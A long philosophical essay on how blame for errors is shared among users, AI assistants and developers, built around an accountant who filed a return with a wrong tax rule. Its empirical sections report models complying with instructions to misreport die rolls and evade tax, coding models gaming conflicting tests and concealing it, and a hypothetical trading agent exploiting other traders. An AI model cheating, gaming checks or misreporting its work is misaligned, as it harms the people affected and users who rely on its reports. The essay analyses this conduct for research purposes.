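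Critics also object that a mechanism can be responsive to reasons in general and still fail to recognise a particular one. If a person could not have recognised the reason against what she did, it seems wrong to blame her, yet she may meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. The assistant could be reliable on most tax law and still miss the rule about vans. This objection would help the accountant if nobody in her position could have discovered the mistake, but she could have looked the rule up.

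If the accountant chose to stop checking, we may be able to blame her for what followed, even if she no longer thought about the possibility of error. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for basing responsibility for a later harm on an earlier choice that the person did control. Stephen Rainey doubts that tracing is enough for people who speak through a neural implant. According to Heinrichs and colleagues, he thinks that it neglects the content of what the person says, though it may still be a rough guide to responsibility for the results of saying it. By the same reasoning, the accountant's earlier decision to stop checking does not show that she accepted this particular rule, though it may still be a reason to hold her responsible for the fine.

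### A model that changes overnight

Fischer and Ravizza hold that people take responsibility for kinds of mechanism, so they don't have to do so again before every action. This works well for memory and deliberation, which change slowly. But suppose the developer replaced the model behind the assistant on Tuesday night, and from Wednesday morning the assistant got the rule about vans wrong, though it had been right before. The accountant's trust would be based on two years of experience with a process that was no longer in use.

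In Case 1 of Derk Pereboom's manipulation examples, others directly and immediately manipulate a man called Plum into acting as he does. In Case 2, they do so only by designing him at the beginning of his life. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes Fischer's view that Plum can be responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1, where he fails the conditions for owning the mechanism. Fischer's view does not depend on the manipulation being intentional. That matters for the accountant, because a developer who updates a model for thousands of customers is not trying to influence what she decides about her client's van.

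Training a model before the accountant uses it resembles Case 2, because she meets the finished product, learns how it tends to behave and can then make its use her own. An unannounced update looks more like Case 1, since it changes the process after she has accepted it, without giving her a chance to respond. The resemblance is only partial, because Plum's manipulators produce his decision, whereas the accountant can still read the new answer and reject it.

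She may also know that developers update their models. If so, she has arguably accepted that the model will change, much as a manager might accept a different temporary worker from an agency each week. The manager can't vouch for each worker, but he is responsible for having some way to catch their mistakes. On this view, a user can be responsible for relying on a changeable model without being responsible for every version of it. The accountant's fault would then be that she had no routine for testing the assistant after an update. It is much harder to blame her for that if the developer concealed the update.

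Heinrichs and colleagues describe a proposal by Karina Vold and Xinyuan Liao that applies here. Some users of neural prostheses have suddenly lost access to them, which suggests that they never owned the devices in the way theories of extended cognition require. Vold and Liao still want to count the devices as parts of the users' cognitive systems, and suggest that "co-ownership" better describes the relationship. If the accountant and the developer co-own the assistant in a similar sense, it can be part of her reasoning without its errors being hers alone.

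### Extenders that create or suppress moral agency

The accountant can be excused for one mistake and still be a responsible adult. Telakivi and colleagues ask instead whether an AI extender can change its user's standing as a moral agent, at least in some part of life. They adapt three conditions from Kenneth Himma. A moral agent must be able to choose freely, able to deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and motivated and able to act on that deliberation. They then imagine six people, three who come to meet a condition with an extender's help and three who stop meeting one because of it.

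Riku, like some autistic people, has difficulty recognising other people's emotions and often fails to notice that he has upset someone. He would like to take their feelings into account, but he can't deliberate about a situation he hasn't noticed. He starts wearing a smart helmet that detects signs of emotion in faces, movements and tone of voice, and he gradually learns to use this information when he decides what to do. He now meets the condition of deliberation in a new class of social situations, so other people can hold him responsible for how he behaves in them.

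The helmet gives Riku an ability he lacked, and he can therefore be fairly blamed for things he couldn't be before. But he isn't necessarily to blame when the helmet is wrong. If it reports that an angry man is amused and Riku makes a joke, Riku is a moral agent with a good excuse. The ownership argument doesn't distinguish between being open to blame and being at fault.

The other two enabling cases concern freedom and motivation. Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she cannot choose freely. A wearable device then improves her impulse control. Lisa, who is depressed, knows what she ought to do but can't bring herself to start. A "motivation pump" tracks her moods, recommends good moments to act and releases chemicals that strengthen her motivation. Telakivi and colleagues admit motivation is probably the hardest of the three to supply from outside.

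Jari, by contrast, has no difficulty to begin with, but self-help books have convinced him that he could be better, so he buys a device that promises to improve his memory. At first he enjoys recalling incidents he had forgotten. Then the device begins to give him vivid images of events that never happened and to connect people with the wrong incidents, much as a language model invents facts. His view of his own life and the people around him becomes distorted. He begins to base moral decisions on reasons that would never have moved him before, and he can no longer deliberate adequately.

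Reko and Sari lose other capacities. Reko's planning app takes over more and more of his daily decisions until the choices come from the app, not him. Sari buys a "moral enhancer" to relieve her of difficult decisions, but gradually loses the motivation to follow its prompts because they don't feel like her own.

The accountant's situation is much less serious than Jari's. One false belief about vans doesn't prevent her from reasoning about what she owes her clients. A decline like Reko's is the more realistic danger for her, if she can no longer prepare a return without the assistant or tell when to overrule it.

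Telakivi and colleagues think that how we judge people like Jari and Reko should depend partly on whether they chose the device and knew the risks. The two could probably recover by giving it up, but such devices may be addictive, and old skills fade. Refusing the technology also becomes harder as society comes to depend on it, and a choice made under that pressure is a weaker basis for blame.

The two groups of cases prompt different intuitions about where the agent ends. We readily say that Riku and his helmet together form a moral agent, which Riku alone was not in those situations. But we describe Jari as a moral agent whose device prevents him from acting as one. Both people are coupled to an extender, so the difference needs a justification. Telakivi and colleagues justify it by distinguishing being part of someone's thinking from being part of that person as an agent. We identify a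 moral agent by the capacities that make someone one, and whatever supplies those capacities belongs to the agent. Riku's helmet therefore belongs to the agent because it helps create his moral agency, whereas Jari's device does not, because it suppresses agency he already had.

It is more reasonable to apply this rule to what an extender does for a person's capacities over time than to single errors. An assistant that has improved the accountant's work for two years does not become an alien influence because of one mistake about a van. If we applied the rule to single errors, an extender would stop being part of the agent whenever it did harm, and the ownership argument would fail. That would be far too convenient, since the accountant could claim the assistant's successes and disown its failures.

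### Whether the extended view changes the ethics

Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink for the claim that the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation do not change at all between the extended and embedded views. But Clowes and colleagues conclude only that "some ethical concerns survive" a move from one view to the other, and they add that the choice of view seems to have important consequences. Privacy is their clearest example of a surviving concern. A stranger who reads Otto's notebook learns private things about him, whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

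Tampering provides the strongest argument that the choice between the extended and embedded views matters. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Clowes and colleagues imagine an intruder who changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook to 43rd Street while Otto sleeps. On the extended view, the intruder has replaced one of Otto's beliefs without his knowledge, while on the embedded view, the intruder has falsified a record Otto relies on, which is a serious but more familiar wrong. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos go further and compare deliberately destroying a phone that has become part of someone's mind to assaulting their brain.

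Defenders of the embedded view can answer that the law already protects property, and that such comparisons exaggerate what is done to a material object. The extended view doesn't imply a simple ban on interference either. Clowes and colleagues describe an app that supplies facts about women's basketball and sometimes gets them wrong. On this view, when the maker fixes the fault, the fix changes what the user believes, perhaps without her being asked. She is unlikely to object, and leaving the fault in place could be worse.

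Tampering also counts against the ownership argument, because if the model is part of the user's mind, tampering with it gives her a new excuse. If a developer's careless update damages part of the accountant's mind, she is a victim of the update as well as the source of the wrong return. We don't usually blame people for mistakes caused by an injury that someone else has just inflicted on them.

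Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza use extension to excuse people in this way. Tomczyk reports their example of a necklace with a chemical sensor that makes an annoying noise when its wearer drinks alcohol. When the necklace fails, the wearer gets drunk. Farina and Lavazza argue that the necklace had become part of the wearer as a moral agent, so it would be unjust to judge the person without it as if nothing were missing. Their conclusion is attractive, but we can reach it without their premise. We also make allowances for someone who oversleeps because a reliable alarm clock failed, and we don't think the clock was part of the sleeper.

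The extended view may therefore affect how seriously we take an attack on a person's devices. It makes much less difference to whether she is to blame for an error, because what she controlled and could have foreseen is the same on both views.

### Blame inside one extended person

When a committee makes a bad decision, each member may have contributed so little that nobody seems much to blame. This is usually called diffusion of responsibility. Heinrichs (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Extended Minds*, raises the possibility of an "intrapersonal" version, in which responsibility diffuses within one extended person. The accountant's share of the blame might then shrink, even though she was the only human involved, because the model chose the rule, its memory supplied the facts about the client, and she pressed the key.

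Heinrichs traces such counterintuitive results to a conflict between two ideas: that a person's surroundings can be part of her thinking, and that individuals are what we should explain and evaluate. The conflict is easier to see with AI than with a notebook, because AI does enough by itself to look like a rival source of the decision. Heinrichs takes the results as a reason to doubt the theory of the extended mind.

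A defender of the theory could deny that blame diffuses in this way. We don't assign part of a person's blame to her memory, because memory can't be blamed for anything. If language models can't be blamed either, we can't assign any of the accountant's blame to the assistant. The people who built the assistant can be blamed, but then we are dividing responsibility between people, as we would with any defective product. Legal liability is a separate matter, and Heinrichs notes that lack of control often doesn't limit it, since parents are liable for what their children do.

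Cash (2010) would treat cognition and responsibility as fundamentally communal, and individual responsibility as a special case derived from them. We could then assess the whole practice in which the accountant, her firm and the developer take part. This removes the conflict that Heinrichs describes, but the client still wants to know whether this accountant did wrong, and we would need a way to determine that from our assessment of the practice.

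Tomczyk takes the opposite position, accepting that cognitive processes can extend into devices but denying that the agent extends with them. She argues that an autonomous agent must experience itself as the source of its actions and have access to the content of its own intentions. In a system made up of a person and a device, only the person does both. She draws on Chalmers's argument that consciousness stays in the brain even when beliefs extend beyond it. Conscious information has to be directly available to control a person's actions, whereas Otto has to look at his notebook before he can use its contents.

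Tomczyk illustrates the problem she wants to avoid with a thought experiment in which Otto commits a crime and remembers it only through his notebook. If the notebook is part of Otto, the criminal is Otto-plus-notebook, and a court that took the notebook away would apparently be punishing somebody else. Tomczyk concludes that we should punish Otto, who alone experienced committing the crime, even if he needs the notebook to be fit for blame. She concedes that such awkward consequences do not refute the idea of an extended agent, and bases her argument on consciousness.

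The feeling of being in charge is a doubtful test, since people can have it while a device is steering them. For questions of blame, it is enough that only the accountant can understand the client's complaint, recognise that it is fair and change how she works. She is therefore the right person to blame for any wrong by the extended system that was her fault, but this leaves open how much of it was.

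A device can act without its user acting. Tomczyk discusses wheelchairs that people steer through a brain-computer interface. Suppose the user intends to move, but a fault lets the device take over, and it happens to move the chair exactly as she wanted. She did not move the chair, because her intention was not the immediate cause of its motion. In version B, however, the accountant's decision to file comes between the model's error and the fine. For a wheelchair user to be autonomous in using such a device, Tomczyk would also require that she consciously chose it, knew at least that there were risks, and checked its reliability from time to time. The accountant stopped checking, which may make her decision to file less autonomous and also gives us a reason to blame her.

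### Physicians who reason with AI

The same dispute arises in practice in medicine, where clinicians use AI systems to help choose treatments. *The augmented physician* describes AI as an extension of human cognition rather than an autonomous decision maker. Such descriptions make the technology sound less threatening to physicians, but combined with the ownership argument, they would also make every error the physician's own.

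Developers reach a similar result without any theory of the mind. They say that their systems only inform the decisions clinicians make, so clinicians hold the responsibility by default. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, consider this unjust when a system has influenced the clinician's judgement, as its makers intended. They use what each party could have foreseen as a guide to sharing responsibility.

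*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that clinicians remain fully accountable because nobody can transfer accountability to an AI system, which has no capacity for ethical judgement. This is compatible with the objection by Smith and colleagues, who want the companies, not the software, to bear some of the responsibility. Most participants in a British interview study, *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), agreed that clinicians should ultimately answer for what happens to patients. But one doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame for wrong advice falls on the developers.

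Marco Stier considers whether treating a physician and an AI system as one coupled cognitive system would settle who is responsible. As Heinrichs and colleagues summarise his argument, a responsibility gap remains even then, and he is pessimistic about closing it. We should expect such a gap if making the software part of the physician's mind isn't enough to make the physician blameworthy for its errors. Joining the two into one system doesn't give the physician any more control over those errors or any better means of detecting them.

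Whether there is a gap depends on the details of the case. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) points out that loss of control, like ignorance, does not excuse a person if her own recklessness caused it. *Diffused responsibility* (2022) describes a clinician who follows an AI system's recommendation of surgery over radiotherapy. The patient's health makes surgery risky, and the patient suffers serious harm. In one variant, the clinician fundamentally disagrees with the recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right before.

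If the system was part of her mind, we could say she had two conflicting judgements and acted on the wrong one. People do that without any technology, as when a doctor dismisses a doubt because her first impressions are usually correct. We would still have to ask whether the system's record covered patients like this one, and whether she had time to get a second opinion. If she had a specific reason to think surgery was dangerous for this patient, a long run of correct recommendations for other patients is a poor excuse for ignoring it.

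## How well users check and restrain a model they rely on

The accountant was negligent if she could have looked up the rule about the van and it was unreasonable not to. A person is negligent when she fails to take the care that a reasonable person in her position would take, even if the risk never crosses her mind. How much care is reasonable depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how much trouble a check would be. Looking up one rule takes a few minutes and could save the client a fine, but checking every line of every return might take so long that the assistant would be useless.

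Sometimes, though, a product's design leads people not to check. If a manufacturer sells two drugs in nearly identical boxes and a pharmacist hands over the wrong one, she should have read the label, but she is less to blame than if the boxes had looked different. A model whose mistakes read as fluently as its correct answers may give users a similar partial excuse. The strength of that excuse depends on how often people accept a model's wrong answers and whether they could catch more of them if they tried.

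### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants to study how well users check a model's answers. The experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o as much as they liked before typing their own answer. Without telling them, the researchers had set the assistant to give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

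The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without an assistant. The others consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the assistant answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly on questions where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong.

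The assistant also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone, and their ratings did not fall significantly when more of the assistant's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a related effect, which persists even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial reason to be accurate.

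Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt a model's output with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition or deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Someone who surrenders meets the condition of automatic endorsement.

The term "surrender" implies more about people's thinking than the experiments measured. Shaw and Nave counted as surrender every case in which someone consulted the assistant and repeated its wrong answer. Across the experiments, this was 73.2% of the cases where participants consulted it and it was wrong. In another 19.7% they rejected its answer and found the right one, and in the rest they rejected it but still got the question wrong. But the assistant's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people working alone also got more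 than half of the questions wrong. Some participants had probably made the same mistake before they asked, and others may have considered the assistant's explanation and found it convincing.

A better measure of the harm is how far people fell below what they could do alone. In the second experiment, participants without a time limit were right 46.9% of the time when they had to answer unaided. Those who used the assistant at least twice were right only 20.4% of the time when it was set to be wrong. Frequent users did no worse than the others on a short intelligence test. So the assistant led many people into errors they would otherwise have avoided.

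### Whether they could have done better

The second experiment, with 485 participants, also tested whether haste made people follow wrong advice. Participants who had only 30 seconds for each question were less accurate than those with unlimited time, but they followed wrong advice about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). Time pressure mainly made it harder to find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one.

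The third experiment matters most for blame. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. They offered about half of them 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they had got it right. These participants rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

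"I couldn't help it" is a weak excuse for many of the people who followed wrong advice, because a small payment and some feedback led others in the same position to do better. But even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they received, so some of them did find it hard to reject wrong advice.

The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because participants received both or neither. This matters for the accountant because her clients pay her to be right, but she gets little feedback. The tax office may object long after she has filed and may never notice some errors. If people need feedback to check well, she has a better excuse than her professional position suggests, though she could create some feedback by testing the assistant on rules she already knows.

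### Physicians and radiologists

A model's errors can also mislead professionals, who know more than the participants in these experiments and have more reason to be careful. In a trial that NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions that one group received, and that group reasoned significantly worse about the diagnoses than the group whose suggestions were free of errors. The course evidently did not make the physicians immune, although the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

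Experience seems to protect users only partly from a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experiment was a simulation, and real products may err less often, but as in version B, a good record had made people less careful just before the errors began.

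Better design can make people more careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and colours from the judgments of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

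If a simple warning improves physicians' reasoning, a company that leaves it out makes its users' errors more likely, which supports the partial excuse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports, however, that explanations of a system's decisions don't consistently reduce uncritical acceptance and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Users also defer more when an output is harder to verify. The accountant can look up her rule, so her excuse is weaker than that of a radiologist, who can't look up the correct reading of a new mammogram.

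Outside such experiments, reliance may be less complete. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's assessments. But the trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how many the physicians would have missed.

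### Telling a machine to cheat

A user who wants an honest result may fail to check a model's work for mistakes. A user may also give a model a goal that it can reach by cheating, and ask no questions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this second failing with a standard test of honesty in which participants could earn more by lying. Participants privately watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents.

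In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
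| They chose one of three sets of training data | They chose the set with only true reports | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | They chose "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

The last figure depends partly on a strict standard, which counted any of the five positions between the dial's two ends as partial cheating, even the one closest to full accuracy. A participant who chose one as a compromise may not have thought of it as a lie. But the strict standard cannot account for the participants who cheated to the fullest extent, who made up between a third and a half of those who only had to set a goal, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

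Study 2 repeated the experiment with 801 people and let those in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar to those in the first study, so the cheating did not depend on forcing people to delegate to a machine.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of asking for a lie. It is hard to write the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" without seeing that you are cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. Even writing rules lowered honesty by about 20 points, which the researchers had not expected.

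Vague instructions barely excuse these participants. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each set of data, the most common expectations were accurate. People who chose the dishonest data could therefore foresee roughly what they would get, even if they avoided thinking about it. Similarly, if the accountant tells an AI agent to make a client's tax as low as possible and it invents a deduction, she isn't excused just because she never mentioned inventing one. She is more at fault than if she had honestly trusted a wrong rule about a van.

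In Study 3, 390 people wrote ordinary-language instructions for a human and for a machine to report die rolls on their behalf. By their own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more from machines than from people. The researchers then recruited 975 other people to carry out the instructions and paid them for complying. When the instructions asked for full cheating, the human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In further tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The models also complied with dishonest instructions written for humans, so differences in wording don't explain the result.

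Study 4 replaced the die roll with a task closer to the accountant's work. Participants earned money and had to declare it, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. They asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they asked human agents to declare. Human agents complied with 26% of the requests for full evasion, and GPT-4 complied with 61%.

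A dishonest employer needs an employee willing to carry out the plan, and many people refuse. A compliant model removes that obstacle, so more depends on the employer's own restraint. Köbis and colleagues found that users could restrain the models by adding a warning. They tested three warnings, from a general reminder about honesty to an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and placed each either in the system's standing instructions or after the user's request. The explicit ban after the user's request worked best, though it did not always stop the cheating. A user can write such a ban in one sentence, but she has to want to restrain the model and anticipate the particular kind of dishonesty.

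### Newer models

Köbis and colleagues tested only models from before 2025. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in a different setting, in which 44 model versions each made 60 attempts at coding tasks that came with a conflicting test. The models cheated in 64.4% of attempts, nearly always by writing a special case into the code, but the rate varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.5 always did. Models released close together also differed. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 5, released the next month, cheated in 1.7%. A user who has learned how far to trust one model may therefore know little about how far to trust its successor.

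Some of this cheating would also be hard for a user to notice. In similar experiments for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), three models clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of the 264 attempts in which they cheated. A model that has cheated can truthfully report that all the tests pass. A user who misses the problem after reading such a report carefully has a much better excuse than one who never reads it.

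These tests measure what a model does when it can't complete a task honestly. Unlike in Köbis and colleagues' experiment, nobody asked these models to cheat, so the tests don't measure whether a model refuses a dishonest request.

### When the model's actions feel like one's own

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more through machines because delegation puts some distance between them and the lie. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, proposes that a highly personalised system can cause the opposite problem by feeling too close. Its example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. The agent's trades look like ones she would make, so she approves them. Under competitive pressure, the agent begins to exploit less informed traders. She may be able to see these trades, but they don't strike her as a wrong she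 should stop.

The theory concerns the sense of agency, the feeling of starting one's own actions and affecting the world through them. In earlier experiments, Valérian Chambon and Patrick Haggard found that people feel more in control when they can select an action easily, even if the movement is the same. The anonymous paper extends this to AI. When a system's choice fits what the user intended, she recognises it as what she would have chosen and feels that it is hers, a state the paper calls "proxy agency". People mostly examine an action morally when it seems to clash with their intentions or values, so an action that feels like their own has to go further wrong before they notice.

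This differs from making excuses for a harm that one has already noticed. It also differs from deferring to a machine because it seems more expert. The theory makes three predictions:

1. With a generic system, people's sense of agency should fall as the system does more of the work. With a personalised one, it should hold steady or rise at first, and be strongest when the system suggests or drafts an action that the user can still reject. Harmful actions should be least likely to attract scrutiny at that point.
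2. If a personalised agent starts to behave aggressively in competition for a scarce resource, its user should keep feeling that the actions are hers and be slow to overrule it.
3. Training the agent differently, so that it is less disposed to harm others, should reduce the harm with less damage to the user's sense of agency than warnings or blocked actions cause.

Nobody has yet tested these predictions. The first allows several shapes of curve, so the main test is whether personalisation changes how automation affects the sense of agency at all. The second would fail if users began overruling the agent as soon as it became aggressive. The third would need revision if simple blocks worked just as well. The earlier findings give the theory only modest support, because easy choices in a laboratory are very different from years of using a trading agent.

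If the theory is right, the accountant in version B might miss an unlawful deduction because the return reads like one she would have written. That could partly excuse her for missing it, but not necessarily for letting the assistant draft every return in her style without arranging an independent check. The paper says its account does not absolve users, since people can feel that an action is theirs and still fail to examine it.

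### From failure rates to blame

Even if eight accountants in ten would have accepted the wrong rule about the van, accepting it was not necessarily reasonable, just as speeding is not necessarily reasonable when most drivers do it. A high failure rate excuses people only if it reflects a real difficulty and not a common lack of effort. Seeing how people do when they have good reason to try helps distinguish the two, so Shaw and Nave's third experiment is more informative about blame than their first.

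Their participants also had no client to protect. Copying a wrong answer to a puzzle harmed nobody and broke no duty, so the experiment measured carelessness at most, and we can't infer from it how many participants deserved blame. Participants who evaded the tax in Köbis and colleagues' fourth study came closer to a moral wrong, because they kept money that would have gone to a charity.

Two years of reliance may also differ from a single session. Shaw and Nave leave open whether trust grows or weakens with experience. A long-term user might stop noticing errors, or learn where her assistant tends to make them. In either case, her blame depends partly on what she noticed. An accountant who suppressed a doubt about the van is more to blame than one who never had one, though both would count as having followed the model's advice.

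A company that sells an assistant to thousands of accountants can foresee from averages that many of them will file the assistant's mistakes, but averages can't establish whether any one accountant was careless.

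## How blame can be divided between user, model and developer

The accountant may have been careless not to check the rule about the van, and the developer may have been careless to sell an assistant that gets such rules wrong. Blaming the developer does not necessarily make the accountant less to blame, just as two people who steal a piano together are each guilty of theft. Damages are closer to a fixed amount, and what one of them pays reduces what the other owes, because the client should recover the fine only once.

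### Separate faults, joint action and many small acts

Philosophers often distinguish three ways that several people can be responsible for one harm, though they don't use the terms consistently. In shared responsibility, each person is at fault for a separate part of the harm, as when a speeding driver hits a cyclist who has no lights. In collective responsibility, people act together, as when thieves carry off a piano together. In distributed responsibility, many people each do something small that would be harmless alone, and only the total causes damage.

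In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint action are accountable for what the group does, even if their own contribution made no difference. Thousands of airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, and almost no crew noticeably affected the firestorm on its own. Kutz holds each airman accountable because each meant to do his part in the raid.

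The accountant and the developer have never met, but they share a limited aim, since both intend her to prepare tax returns with the assistant. This doesn't make them complicit in the error, because the returns were meant to be lawful and the wrong rule defeated that aim. They would be complicit if the developer had advertised a tool for hiding income and she had bought it for that purpose.

Christian List and Philip Pettit say in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent in its own right, roughly, when it forms judgments and goals through some organised procedure and acts on them. They think such a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options on the evidence, and controls which option it takes.

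A company can meet these conditions, and its judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose three managers agree to delay the assistant's release if its errors are frequent and accountants are likely to miss them. One manager believes both claims, another believes only the first, and the third believes only the second. A majority accepts each claim, but two of the three managers vote against the delay. The company therefore releases a product that it should have delayed according to its own majority judgments, although each manager voted consistently. Blaming the managers individually could miss the flaw in how the company makes decisions.

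The developer can therefore be a group agent, but the accountant and the developer do not form one together, because they have no shared procedure for forming judgments. If both were at fault, their faults were separate.

*AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* suggests a different grouping, in which a person and an AI system work on a task together and share responsibility for the result. The accountant and the model would then be joint actors. This grouping fits poorly with the view that the model is part of her reasoning, since Telakivi and colleagues deny that a person and her extender form a collective. It also presupposes that a model can be responsible for something.

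An assistant could also cause harm as a result of many small acts by its users. Suppose the developer trains it on the suggestions that accountants accept. Thousands of them accept a slightly wrong rule in cases where it changes nothing. No accountant does harm alone, but together they make the assistant more likely to suggest the rule in cases where it matters.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) discuss a similar case in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. A hundred fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to do so and concludes that his own restraint would be pointless. They all overfish, and the fish die out. If we look only at the difference each man could expect to make, his blame is close to zero, yet the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have achieved by coordinating,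 and how hard that would have been. The fishermen deserve a lot of blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but little if they have no common language. In the training example, the accountants can't easily compare notes, while the developer sees everyone's corrections and so could have prevented the harm most easily.

The van is a simpler case, because one wrong answer and one missed check were enough to cause the fine.

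### How crucial each act was

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), offer a way to measure each party's contribution. They start from the familiar test that an act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test fails when a result has more causes than it needs. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped to elect him. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how much would have to change before a particular vote became decisive:

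degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An act's degree of responsibility for a result is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the result depends on that act. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the winner, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 and each of the candidate's voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. An act that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0.

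In version B of the accountant's case, the fine required both a wrong rule from the assistant and a missed check by the accountant. Had either not happened, the return would have been correct, so k is 0 for both and each scores 1. The scores add up to 2 because each measures how crucial one factor was, rather than its share of the blame. If the deployer skipped a test that would have caught the error, that omission also scores 1, and the other scores stay the same.

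One of these scores is for the assistant's error, and it applies to the developer only if the developer could have prevented that error, for instance by training or testing the model differently.

Now suppose the accountant already had the same false belief about vans, and either her belief or the assistant's answer alone would have put the wrong figure in the return. The assistant's answer becomes decisive only if we first change her belief, so k is 1 and the answer scores 1/2. Her belief also scores 1/2, for the same reason. Her missed check still scores 1, because looking up the rule would have exposed the mistake whatever its source. Her false belief therefore lowers the score of the assistant's error but not that of her own omission.

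These results depend on how we describe the case. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken it, each throw scores 1/2. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's throw scores 0, although it would have broken the bottle a moment later. The accountant's false belief may be like Billy's throw. If she copied the assistant's answer without consulting her own view, her belief played no part in the error and scores 0.

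Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that people who agree on the definition can still disagree about how a case should be described. He considers this an advantage because it directs the argument to what actually happened. For the accountant, that means finding out whether she relied on the assistant, on her memory or on the fact that the two agreed, though she may not know this herself.

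### Shares that add up to one

Some theorists prefer shares that add up to a total. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It points out that this value compares the parties within one case, whereas Chockler and Halpern's scores allow comparisons between different cases. Friedenberg and Halpern also use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members.

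Applying it to the van means imagining the parties deciding one at a time to act properly, in every possible order. A party's share of the blame is the fraction of orders in which its decision is the one that averts the fine. Leaving costs and uncertainty aside, either the accountant or the developer could have averted the fine alone. Whichever of them comes first averts it, so each gets half the blame.

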